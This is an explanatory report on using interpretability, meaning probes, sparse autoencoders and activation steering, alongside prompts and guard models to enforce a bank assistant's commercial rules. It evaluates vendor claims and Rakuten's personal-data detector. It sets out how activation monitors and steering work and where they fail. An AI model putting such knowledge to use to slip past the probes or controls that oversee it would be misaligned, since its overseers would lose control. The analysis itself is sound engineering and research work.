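# Using interpretability and steering to enforce commercial content policies

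## Business content rules and the ways to enforce them inside a model

A commercial content policy is a rule that a business sets, for its own reasons, about what a language model may say. The purpose might be to protect its brand or to keep a customer-service chatbot on topic and out of legal trouble. The business can write the rule into the model's instructions or filter the model's inputs and outputs. Research in interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, has made another method possible. Software can read and change the numbers inside a model while the model composes an answer, so that the model avoids a topic without a written instruction.

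### Commercial rules and safety rules

A safety policy is a rule meant to prevent serious harm to people, and the company that developed the model usually sets it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a fairly small set of hard rules that neither businesses nor users can override, mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking. It also describes a larger set of defaults that both can change. Commercial policies work by changing these defaults. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives wide latitude to *operators*, the businesses that build services on its model, Claude. Claude should follow an operator's restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the operator doesn't give one. The document's example is an airline that forbids its chatbot to discuss the weather, probably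 because customers might mistake a remark about storms for an official statement about delays.

The developer's safety policy covers everyone who uses the model and protects users and third parties. An operator's commercial policy covers only its own service and protects the operator, sometimes at the user's expense. For example, a bank may stop its chatbot from telling customers whether another bank pays more interest, even though they would be better off knowing. If a model breaks a safety policy, somebody may get hurt. If it breaks a commercial policy, the operator may face embarrassment, lost customers or trouble with a regulator, which can be serious. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, notes that the chatbot outputs of American brokers may count as regulated communications, which the firms must then review and retain.

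Commercial rules can work against users, so Anthropic sets some protections that operators cannot override. Operators may limit what Claude helps with, but they may not use it against its users. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should also refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

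Many rules serve both commercial and protective purposes. The GDPR, the European data-protection law, forbids firms to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that turns this principle into a rule that data must be deleted within ninety days. The firm chooses the deadline, but the law protects the people whose data the firm holds. Rules on financial advice are similar, because a bad recommendation can cost a customer their savings and the bank a fine. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud text filter, opens with a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. AWS also offers the filter to call centres for redacting personal data.

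The exact wording of mixed rules like these matters more than the label. Rhodes and Singer argue in *BMMS* (2026) that an operator in a regulated industry needs to know whether a system does what a particular rulebook requires. General tests for toxicity or over-refusal (declining requests that the policy allows) do not measure this.

### A bank's assistant

Suppose that a British bank runs an assistant on its website under these rules:

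1. It may explain the bank's own products.
2. It may not recommend a particular investment, except that it may pass on a ready-made suggestion to a customer whom the bank has matched to the group for which it designed that suggestion.
3. It may not discuss competitors.

The exception in rule two is based on UK financial regulation. Since April 2026, British banks with permission from the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), have been able to offer "targeted support", which the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) introduced for people who don't get full financial advice. Under the FCA's *COBS 9B.4 Design of targeted support service*, a firm defines a segment of consumers in advance and assigns ready-made suggestions to it. The FCA's rulebook allows the firm to give a client a suggestion only after it has used reasonable skill and care to establish that the client fits the segment.

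This makes rule two hard to enforce, because whether a reply breaks it depends on a fact that may not appear in the reply. "Savers in your position often do well to move spare cash into our balanced fund" is permitted for a matched customer but breaks the rule for an unmatched one. A detector that checks only whether a reply resembles an investment recommendation will treat both cases the same. AWS advises customers not to write exceptions into a blocked topic. It also advises against using topics to catch a competitor's name and recommends a word filter instead. A word filter would enforce rule three crudely, because it would also block a customer who asks how to move an account over from another bank.

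Rule one is a permission, so the assistant can fail to follow it by over-refusing. For example, it might decline to explain a fund's charges because the question mentions investing, even though declining breaks no prohibition.

### Where a rule can act

An operator can apply these rules at four points, which differ mainly in how much access to the model they need.

| Enforcement point | What the operator supplies | Access needed |
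|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The rule in words | Permission to send instructions to the model |
| Fine-tuning | Example conversations that follow the rule | The model's weights, or a training service run by whoever holds them |
| Guard model or LLM judge | Labelled examples, or the rule in words | The text going in and coming out |
| Activations | Contrasting example texts, or a concept already located inside the model | The model's internal state while it runs |

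The system prompt, a block of instructions ahead of the conversation, takes the least work to set up. It works well for one rule at a time. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules of 30 invented companies into system prompts and tested the resulting chatbots. Across five models, the error rate was 2.4–4.2% when a question tested a single rule and 16–49% when one reply had to satisfy several of the same rules. Longer questions had about the same error rates as shorter ones, so length alone does not explain the gap. The bank would get such questions daily. If a customer asks, "Which of your funds suits someone retiring in five years, and what does it charge?", the model should answer the second half and, for most customers, refuse the first.

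Fine-tuning trains the model further so that the rule ends up in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Alignment Studio* (2024) describes how IBM did this with its own business conduct guidelines. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports that a small Llama model trained to refuse blacklisted topics correctly handled over 99% of test queries on those topics. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the test queries came from the same batches of 100 as the training queries. A business also has to retrain the model if it changes its mind about a topic.

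A guard model is a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not. Most guard models never receive the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples, from which it has to infer what the policy allows. OpenAI's newer guard model takes the written policy as an input and reasons about it. This takes more time and computing power, and a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to do the same classification. The prompt in *AdaGuard* (2026), for instance, instructs the judge to reason about each policy separately before giving a verdict. In some domains, OpenAI internally combines a fast classifier, which has a low threshold for flagging content, with a slower reasoning model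 that reviews the flagged content.

Working on a model's activations requires more access than any filter does. An operator that rents a model through an ordinary API sees only text. To work on activations, it must either run a model with downloadable weights on machines it controls or buy the service from a company that does. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, by engineers at an American finance company, describes the first option, running Google's Gemma 3 27B on rented processors.

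### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and produces 5,376 numbers per token at each one. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions. Many researchers suspect that concepts such as refusal or sentiment occupy only a few of the possible directions in that space, a hypothesis described in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026).

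The usual way to find the direction for a concept is to average the activations on texts that show the concept, average those on texts that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but a example with two shows the arithmetic. If two texts that recommend an investment give the activations (2, 6) and (4, 4), and two texts that only describe a product give (1, 0) and (5, 2), the averages are (3, 5) and (3, 1), and the difference of means is (0, 4). Dividing by its length, 4, gives the direction v = (0, 1). The first coordinate varies within each group, but it averages 3 in both, so it cancels in the subtraction.

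A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from activations. The simplest one takes the dot product of the activations h and the direction v, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. With v = (0, 1), a new text at h = (3, 4) scores 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, and another at (6, 2) scores 2. The two groups had average scores of 5 and 1, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 3. The probe flags the first text because its score is above the threshold, and lets the second through.

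Sadhu and colleagues built a compliance detector this way from ten labelled pairs of texts, using further labelled examples to choose the layer and the threshold. Once the model has processed a text, scoring it takes a single dot product. Their direction points from violation towards compliance, so a high score indicates compliance, whereas in guard models a high score indicates a violation. The choice of sign is arbitrary, but mixing up the two conventions silently reverses every verdict.

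A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any concept in mind. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + β‖f‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes bad copies. The second, the sum of the feature sizes weighted by β, pushes most features to zero, so that each text activates only a few. Ideally each feature then stands for one concept, though somebody still has to work out which. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, by a company that specialises in interpretability, describes having another language model look at the texts that activated each feature and write a label. The labels were often good, but the method struggled with many of the most influential features, which tended to be active on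 punctuation and formatting marks.

### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of real violations that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it flags. Suppose the bank's assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, 100 of which break rule two. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 harmless replies. Only about one in six flagged replies breaks the rule, so if every flagged reply is blocked, most of the people inconvenienced asked for nothing improper.

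Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. AUROC summarises a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random violation scores above a random non-violation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the four-text example, the violations score 6 and 4 and the permitted texts score 0 and 2, so every violation outranks every permitted text and the AUROC is 1. If a permitted text that scores 5 is added, five of the six pairs of a violation and a permitted text are in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.83.

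A detector can have a high AUROC even when its threshold is badly placed. Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.908 for the guard model Qwen3Guard on regulatory cases, but at its built-in threshold its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are right, was only 0.158. Resetting the threshold with a few labelled examples raised the F1 score to 0.804. AUROC also doesn't show whether the detector uses the rule at all. Its verdict may stay the same after someone deletes the rule, a failure that Sadhu and colleagues call rule blindness.

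### Steering by addition and by removal

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. In the version that Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, use, the software adds a multiple of a direction:

h' = h + αv

α sets the strength of the steering. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can turn it on or off without retraining. Ramp Labs averaged the differences between the sentences in about 70 pairs and added the result at a handful of layers. The two sentences in each pair had the same structure, but only one was about expenses. When asked about fluctuating temperatures, the steered model compared them to reimbursement cycles. The engineers also found that different concepts needed different values of α. A value that overwhelmed the model with the long "marine biology" vector had little effect with the short "absurdism" vector. When α was too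 high, the output became repetitive or turned to gibberish.

Removal takes out the part of h that lies along v:

h' = h − α(h·v)v, with v of length one

For h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), the dot product h·v is 4, and the result depends on α as follows.

| α | Calculation | h' | Effect on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) | (3, 0) | gone |
| 0.5 | (3, 4) − 2 × (0, 1) | (3, 2) | halved |
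| −1 | (3, 4) + 4 × (0, 1) | (3, 8) | doubled |

The first coordinate never changes, so the vector that stops the bank's assistant from discussing competitors could make it dwell on them if the sign of α were reversed.

The length of v matters because v appears twice in the formula. With v = (0, 2), full removal would give (3, −12) instead of (3, 0). *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) therefore scales the direction to length one before removing it at every token and every layer.

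Addition with a negative α can also suppress a concept, but it shifts every text by the same amount. Subtracting 4v takes (3, 4) to (3, 0), as removal does, but it takes (6, 2) past zero to (6, −2). Removal subtracts less from a text that contains less of the concept, and nothing from a text that contains none. Researchers also use the two methods for different purposes. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses addition to test whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and removal to test whether the behaviour needs that direction. It also allows for behaviours that occupy several directions, where removing one may leave the others active.

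Software can also steer a model through SAE features. It changes a feature's value, rebuilds the activation from the edited features, adds back the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and lets the model continue. Goodfire found that strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, while suppressing it often took several. A business that wants to block a topic needs suppression, so it may have to change several features.

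### Detection and intervention

A probe does not change the answer by itself. Other software or a person must act on its score, for example by replacing the reply with a stock message or by turning on steering for that reply only (conditional steering). Detection and steering may need different directions, because the direction that detects a concept best is often not the one that changes it best.

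The reason is the scatter within each group, which the difference of means ignores. A better detector corrects for this scatter by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance, a table of how the coordinates vary together. In the four-text example, this correction changes the direction from (0, 1) to one proportional to (−1, 5). It improves detection slightly, raising the ratio of the squared gap between the groups' average scores to the variance within them from 16 to about 17.8. But the new direction is no longer the one along which the two groups differ on average, and steering along it also moves the first coordinate.

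Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two in three models, adjusting the strength of each so that they all disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference of means than the best direction for detection. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the results might differ for a topic such as competitors. Still, a bank that knows its probe detects 95% of investment recommendations knows little about whether steering along the same direction would prevent them.

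## What vendors say they sell

A business that wants to control a model through its activations can build the tools, as Ramp Labs did, or buy them. The closest match on sale for the British bank comes from CTGT, a six-person start-up in San Francisco. In *CTGT*, its entry in the directory of the American start-up investor Y Combinator, the company promises to convert corporate procedures, the rules of US financial regulators and "strict editorial rulebooks" into machine-readable "Policy as Code". It says it enforces these rules "directly at the model's representation layer", meaning on the activations, so the customer doesn't have to retrain anything. It also says it works for Fortune 500 companies, including large financial institutions and media groups, but it doesn't name any of them.

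### From a rulebook to a graph

CTGT launched a product called Mentat in December 2025. Its chief executive introduced it on the technology forum Hacker News and took questions from readers. The thread, Cyril Gorlla's *Launch HN* (2025), explains much more of the mechanism than the directory entry does.

According to Gorlla, customers upload their policies as PDFs, other documents or even transcripts from the office chat program Slack. The software breaks these into elements such as tone, forbidden words and key phrases, and arranges them in a graph, a network of linked items. When a text comes in, the software follows the links to work out which policies apply, given the text and the application that produced it. Gorlla considers this more rigorous than "stuffing 900 FINRA rules into a prompt". (FINRA oversees American brokers.)

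Selecting the few relevant rules could well help, since Liu and colleagues found that models made many more errors when one reply had to satisfy several rules at once. But much also depends on how CTGT's software translates the bank's rules. No list of words or tones can express the exception in the second rule, because it depends on the customer's status in the bank's records. So although the bank writes the policy, the software determines how it is applied, and the bank would have to check the translated rules against the originals.

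### What Mentat does to activations

Mentat's other mechanism is steering. Gorlla's formula, h' = h − α(h·v)v, is the removal formula from the previous section, where v is a direction for an unwanted behaviour such as repeating a misconception. Gorlla says steering adds less than 10 milliseconds of delay on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model in which CTGT first found a direction it associates with censorship.

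Gorlla's main reported result is that suppressing misconception features raised GPT-OSS-120b's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 21% to 70%. GPT-OSS-120b is a downloadable OpenAI model, and TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat popular myths.

This claim is about accuracy rather than following a business rule. The thread's examples of steering concern truthfulness, bias and censorship. When Gorlla explains how a customer's own rules take effect, he describes the graph. He doesn't explain how a sentence in an uploaded PDF would become a direction v. Someone could easily write the contrasting texts for a ban on discussing competitors, but it is hard to see what pair of texts would isolate "a customer whom the bank has matched". Steering may therefore serve to make the model more accurate in general, and the graph to apply the customer's policy.

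Even when the goal is accuracy, somebody has to decide what counts as a misconception. Gorlla's example of a myth was that chameleons change colour for camouflage. A reader objected that camouflage is one of several reasons they do. If the reader is right, steering a model away from this "myth" would make its answer worse.

### The limit set by closed weights

Another reader noticed that CTGT also applied its policies to closed models such as Claude, and asked how it could modify their activations. CTGT can't do this with Claude, because Anthropic holds Claude's weights. Gorlla replied that the policy graph still works on closed models because it doesn't need the weights. The same is true of a second component, which checks facts partly by comparing the model's claims with a database of linked facts.

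A bank could therefore get both mechanisms if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but would get only the one that works from outside the model if it rents Claude. For a bank that rents Claude, CTGT's product belongs with the guard models and filters, regardless of the claims about the representation layer in its directory entry.

The thread's most detailed customer story is of this second kind. An American insurance technology firm used Claude to assign industry codes, which help measure the risk of a person's occupation. Claude produced a code that existed and passed AWS's text filter but was not valid for the year of the claim. CTGT's policy engine caught the error. This was useful, but it required only the code, the year and a list of which codes were valid when, and CTGT could not have edited Claude's activations to do it.

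The same reader asked whether the graph works by changing the prompt, adjusting the probabilities of output tokens or blocking bad replies. Gorlla described how the graph selects policies but did not say which of these happens next. The difference matters to the bank because blocking leaves the customer with a stock message, whereas a changed prompt might produce a compliant answer to the permitted half of the question.

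Closed weights also complicate CTGT's business case. When a reader asked what would happen if model developers built this kind of control themselves, Gorlla answered that his customers object to the same company supplying a model and vouching for its performance, and want an independent third party. But only the developer can steer a closed model, unless it gives someone else access. Customers who insist on independence must either use open weights or accept controls applied outside the model.

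CTGT doesn't rely on steering for everything it releases either. Gorlla's later post, *Show HN*, presents a version of GPT-OSS-120b that CTGT trained further for financial reasoning.

### CTGT's performance figures

According to CTGT's directory entry, its "enterprise deployments" have prevented 96.5% of hallucinations and made accuracy up to 3.3 times higher in specialised tasks. Both figures also match public benchmark results in the launch thread. Gorlla reports 96.5% accuracy on HaluEval-QA, a test of whether models make things up, and the rise from 21% to 70% on TruthfulQA is a 3.3-fold increase. The figures in the entry therefore probably describe public tests rather than customers' work, though the match could be a coincidence. On the same page, CTGT now claims an 80–90% reduction in manual review, while an older announcement further down claims the same reduction in hallucinations.

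One reader of the thread asked whether CTGT's benchmark results showed that adding Anthropic's constitution as a system prompt made every model worse. If they do, the constitution is a weak baseline, because it is a long statement of values that no engineer would choose to improve a model's score on questions about myths. To show that steering beats prompting, CTGT would have to compare it with a prompt written and tuned for the task.

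Another reader asked why Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were missing from the TruthfulQA results, with a note about "elevated rejection". Gorlla said the cause may have been a temporary limit on requests, and that CTGT had corrected the results. Readers can't check a test on a customer's private data the way they can check a public table.

A seller's documents are good evidence of what it offers, and better evidence of the limits it admits, since it has no reason to invent them. A benchmark score shows only how the system performed in the seller's set-up. Neither shows how often the assistant would recommend a fund to the wrong customer. To find out, the bank would need its own test questions, which the seller had not seen while tuning the product. They should include plenty of permitted questions, so that a system that refuses everything fails. The bank should also run the test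 on a good system prompt and a cheap filter, since it would otherwise use those.

### Other offers of internal control

Goodfire made the most explicit pitch for brand control in November 2024. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* suggested that developers could use SAE features to create a company's brand voice for a customer-service agent, turning traits such as conciseness up or down by degrees. A business with ten kinds of customer could adjust the features for each one instead of writing ten prompts. Steering could also depend on the situation, as in Goodfire's example of an agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that the customer is angry. Goodfire presented steering as an addition to a carefully written system prompt.

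A month later Goodfire launched Ember, which gave developers access to such features in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, running on Goodfire's servers. Finding the right features and strengths in the larger model was difficult, so Goodfire added a tool that set them from a short written description. This brings back the problem of translation, because the tool determines which features match the developer's words. Unlike CTGT, Goodfire named early users: Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce group that later used Goodfire's methods to detect personal data, and two firms that test AI systems, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Goodfire listed safety, security and scientific discovery as uses, but not brand voice.

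Goodfire seems to have discontinued Ember's original self-service steering tool, which it pitched in 2024. In February 2026 it added a note to the brand-voice article that its SAE demonstration interface and API "have been deprecated". The company now offers Silico, which Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as a platform for understanding and debugging one's own models. Goodfire also works directly with customers to improve models and monitor them in use, so a bank could presumably hire it to control an assistant's tone.

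Guide Labs builds the controls into the model. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, in which every prediction passes through a layer of concepts that people can understand. The score of each possible token is a linear function of those concepts, so setting one to zero removes exactly what it contributed. In Nguyen's example, a tenant asks about a landlord who won't return a deposit. A user can suppress concept 12348, "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations", to stop the model from mentioning the subject.

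Nguyen tested adding 100 concepts, each on 20 prompts. An LLM judge's average score for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while its score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen concludes that steering "does not seriously trade one for the other". A bank might consider a 16% drop in the quality score serious. It would also want figures for removing concepts, since topic blocking requires removal.

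The method works only on a model with this architecture, so a customer has to adopt Guide Labs' model to use it. The version Nguyen tested continues text and was not trained to follow instructions. In June 2026, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs an instruction-trained version, but only as a research preview for invited users.

Ramp Labs' tool, Steer, lets anyone name a concept, such as expense management, and talk to a model that can turn every answer towards it. Although Ramp Labs calls Steer an experimental project that makes no money, it shows that a finance company's engineers could get a commercial theme into a model's answers without putting it in the prompt.

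| Offer | What it reads or changes | Who sets the rule | Models | Named customers or users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGT's Mentat | Activations, if the weights are available; otherwise text | The customer uploads documents, and software translates them | Reported steering on GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-R1; policy graph also on closed models | None |
| Goodfire's Ember, as launched | SAE features | The developer picks features or describes the behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Rakuten, Apollo Research, Haize Labs |
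| Guide Labs' Steerling-8B | Built-in concepts | The user picks concepts | Its own model only | None |
| Ramp Labs' Steer | Activations at five layers | The user names a concept | Gemma 3 27B | None; a public experiment |

### The same promises from text filters

Enkrypt AI's *Safely Scaling Generative AI* (2025) resembles CTGT's pitch. The customer uploads a PDF of its guidelines or sets rules on a dashboard, and a "Policy Engine" turns them into checks. The examples, which resemble the British bank's, are a chatbot that must never recommend financial products by name and a marketing assistant that must not mention competitors. But Enkrypt AI enforces the rules by filtering the user's message and the model's reply. It says the filters take under 50 milliseconds. When a filter blocks something, the assistant can tell the user why, for example that the request involves recommending a financial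 product. The filters don't need access to activations, so closed weights don't limit Enkrypt AI as they do CTGT.

Other companies provide other parts of what CTGT offers. For publishers with editorial rules, AWS shows how to set up its filter for a newsroom with a few lines of code. For businesses with a written policy, OpenAI offers two sizes of the guard model that takes the policy as an input. Anyone can download either size and use it commercially for free.

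Some filters give the operator a dial as well. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a guard model that computes the probability that a text is unsafe from its scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe":

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The software flags the text if p reaches a threshold τ. With every request, the operator can change τ and choose which categories of content count as unsafe. So continuous adjustment, which Goodfire presented as an advantage of steering over prompting, doesn't require steering.

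Vendor-run benchmarks are no more reliable for filters than for steering. On English replies, Wang and Li report an average F1 score of 88.5 for their model, against 80.5 for the best competitor. Without SafeRLHF, one of the four datasets, that lead shrinks from eight points to about two. Their model scores 95.4 on SafeRLHF, and no competitor scores much above 70. There may be a good reason for this gap, but a buyer who saw only the average would not know to ask about it.

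The market for products that work on activations looks small by comparison. Of the four offers in the table, only CTGT's is currently presented by its maker as a general product for enforcing business rules, and part of it is a text filter. One possible explanation, from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, is that prompts can more efficiently do most of what steering does, and fine-tuning or other training can achieve the more ambitious goals.

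Public sales pages may understate how much businesses use these methods. IBM also works on steering tools, and private contracts aren't always disclosed. Some firms develop their own methods instead of buying them. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their own method for monitoring AI with interpretability.

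### Is the control deterministic?

CTGT calls its constraints "deterministic", in contrast to prompts, which it calls probabilistic. The arithmetic of steering is deterministic, in that the same activations, direction and strength always give the same result. Fully removing a direction v always leaves the activations with no component along v.

But this guarantee applies to a list of numbers in the middle of the model, not to the text the customer reads. Later layers may rebuild the concept from the other coordinates. The model then gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random using them. Suppose a competitor's name and a harmless word have equal scores, so that each has a 50% chance. If steering lowers the name's score by 5, its chance falls to 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. If 10,000 replies a day each reach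 such a choice once, about 67 will still name the competitor.

An operator can remove the randomness by always choosing the token with the highest score. The assistant should then give the same answer whenever it gets exactly the same input, even if that answer breaks the rule.

The behaviour also depends heavily on the settings. Ramp Labs added the vector in the same simple way each time, but tried eight choices of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts, for a total of 1,280 replies. Adding it at five widely spaced layers with a strength of 0.75 produced no unusable replies. At a block of 12 late layers, a strength of 0.55 made 83% of replies unusable, and at all 38 candidate layers, a strength of 0.35 made 73% unusable. The model matters too. Under heavy steering, an earlier version built on the Chinese model Qwen would insert half a sentence of Chinese into an English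 answer about pizza.

Ramp Labs added concepts rather than blocking them, and an LLM judge scored the replies, so these figures don't predict how often a blocked topic would still appear. They do suggest that a company enforcing a long rulebook by steering would need a lot of calibration. It might also have to test rules in combination. Nguyen warns that changing two directions at once in an ordinary model may not produce the sum of their separate effects. Guide Labs has an interest in saying this because it sells an alternative to such models, but the warning is reasonable.

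Output format is a good test of claims to be "deterministic", because software can check it without judgement. *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* describes trying to make a small model produce valid JSON, a data format that programs can read. Fine-tuning gave valid output in 96.6% of 500 tests. Steering alone, with a vector from 100 paired examples, failed, according to the paper's title.

CTGT's own results are not deterministic in the sense a compliance officer would care about. A score of 70% on TruthfulQA means 30% of the answers were wrong, and 96.5% on HaluEval-QA means 3.5% were. These may be excellent scores for a language model, but they are far from the "mathematical certainty" that large businesses require, according to the company's directory entry.

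Vendors can guarantee compliance with some rules. A filter can stop every reply that contains a competitor's exact name, and a lookup can reject every industry code that was not valid in a given year. CTGT's graph may well do both reliably, since Gorlla says that the software follows its links deterministically. But a classifier or language model has to judge whether unfamiliar wording amounts to an investment recommendation, and it can be wrong. CTGT's firmest guarantee to the bank would therefore come from checks on text, and it would cover the third rule much better than the second.

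## Reports from systems in use

Rakuten, a Japanese customer of Goodfire, deployed a detector that uses model activations to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Staff of both companies explained how the detector works and compared it with several alternatives in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025).

### How Rakuten's detector works

The detector looks for names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages, so that Rakuten can remove them before other software processes the message. A shorter account for prospective customers, Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, says the aim was to keep personal data from reaching the companies that provide the models.

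The detector doesn't read the model that answers the customer. It reads a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, that runs beside it as a "sidecar". Suppose a customer writes, "Send the receipt to Aiko Mori at aiko@example.com." The software goes through four steps:

1. It splits the message into tokens, and a long message into chunks of at most 128 tokens.
2. The sidecar processes each chunk, and the software copies the 4,096 activations that it computes for each token at layer 12.
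3. An SAE converts these into 32,768 features and sets all but the largest few to zero.
4. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, reads the features and labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

If the detector works correctly, it labels "Aiko" and "Mori" as names and the tokens of the email address as an email address, and the software can then delete them all. The detector uses only the SAE's encoder, the half that computes features, because it never needs to rebuild the activations.

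A bank that rents Claude can't read its activations because the weights are closed, but it could run Llama next to Claude as a sidecar and read Llama's activations instead. The probe would then detect what the text contains, which is enough to find a phone number, but not what Claude is about to do with the text. This detector is a kind of guard model that classifies text using activations from the middle of a network instead of its final output.

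Rakuten's system doesn't use steering. *PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study from Huawei, did use SAE features to stop a model from revealing email addresses it had memorised from its training data. Suppressing the relevant features cut the leakage rate from 5.15% to zero in the best case, and the model kept over 99.4% of its performance on other tasks. Rakuten was instead worried about data that customers type in themselves, which a filter can remove without altering any model.

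### Invented training data and the priority on recall

Goodfire trained the detector entirely on synthetic messages generated by a language model. Training on real messages would have meant using customers' personal data, and Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production messages. Real messages varied more in length and format than the synthetic ones and contained a different mix of personal data. The most important test was therefore how well each method's performance carried over from synthetic messages to real ones.

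The companies cared most about recall. If the detector misses a phone number, the number goes to another company, and Rakuten can't easily get it back. If it flags a harmless word, the agent loses one word of the message.

### Accuracy and cost

The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data and write down its answer. Goodfire takes this as a sign that a model's activations can hold a lot of information that is hard to get out by prompting. But only the probe had been trained on labelled examples, which may explain much of the gap.

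Results from a third method support this reading. Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to do the same labelling without any interpretability. It did as well as the SAE probe on exact matches, where the detector must mark exactly the right tokens. It beat the probe on partial matches, where the detector must mark at least half of those tokens as personal data of any kind. Neither measure fully fits Rakuten's needs. A detector that marks five tokens of a ten-token address gets a partial match but leaks half the address. If it marks all ten and the word after them, it leaks nothing but fails the exact match.

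The probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, both LLM judges with accuracy comparable to the probe's. The saving therefore depends heavily on which judge the business would otherwise have used. Any probe on the same sidecar would save about as much, with or without an SAE.

DeBERTa would presumably be even cheaper to run, because it is smaller than the sidecar. Goodfire says that fine-tuning is sometimes better, but that probes are easier to extend. Once the sidecar is running, adding a probe costs almost nothing and leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas extending a fine-tuned model requires more training or a second model. If the sidecar cost as much to run as 20 small classifiers, it would save money only for a business that needed more than 20 of them, so a bank with three rules would do better with the small classifiers.

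### What a seller and its customer can show together

Rakuten's involvement makes the report more useful than an ordinary sales page. It allowed a test on production messages, and Rakuten staff put their names to the statement that the company had deployed the system. The report also includes the DeBERTa result, which does little to help Goodfire sell SAEs.

Goodfire is less careful on its page for prospective customers than in its research post. It claims "Best-in-class recall", although DeBERTa did better on partial matches, and it raises the smallest saving from 10 times to 15 times. It also describes protecting information "across 44 million active users", but the research post gives that figure for all of Rakuten's services in Japan, not for its AI agents.

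Neither account includes figures from after the launch, such as how much personal data the detector missed in its first month. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's messages are private. Companies also have little reason to publish a joint report about a failed trial, so one success is weak evidence of how often such projects work. The report does show that a large business found this kind of detector good enough to use.

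### SAE probes against plain probes

It is less clear that the detector needed an SAE, since a plain probe can read the 4,096 activations directly. At Rakuten, the SAE probe lost much less accuracy on real messages than the plain probe, which surprised the researchers. Goodfire acknowledges that most earlier work had found that SAE features gave no advantage and often generalised worse. One of the negative reports it cites came in March 2025 from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

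Goodfire offers four possible reasons for the difference:

- The gap between invented and real messages may have been larger than the gaps in earlier tests.
- Its SAE had only eight times as many features as there were activations, against 32 times in most earlier work. A larger SAE may split one concept over many features, which makes it harder to learn from few examples.
- The detector labelled single tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts.
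- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

The last of these has the most direct support. When Goodfire compared languages on synthetic data, the SAE probe performed best on Japanese and mixed text but not on English. The Japanese SAE had the larger ratio of 32, so an SAE doesn't have to be small for its probe to perform best, at least on data like the training data. A company whose customers mostly write in English, such as a British bank, would have less reason to pay for an SAE.

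A bank might have a reason to use SAE probes if its labels were unreliable. Goodfire deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data, and the SAE probes generally performed better, even in English. But those errors were random. If a bank's staff disagree about what counts as a recommendation, their errors will cluster around the hard cases, and a probe may learn them.

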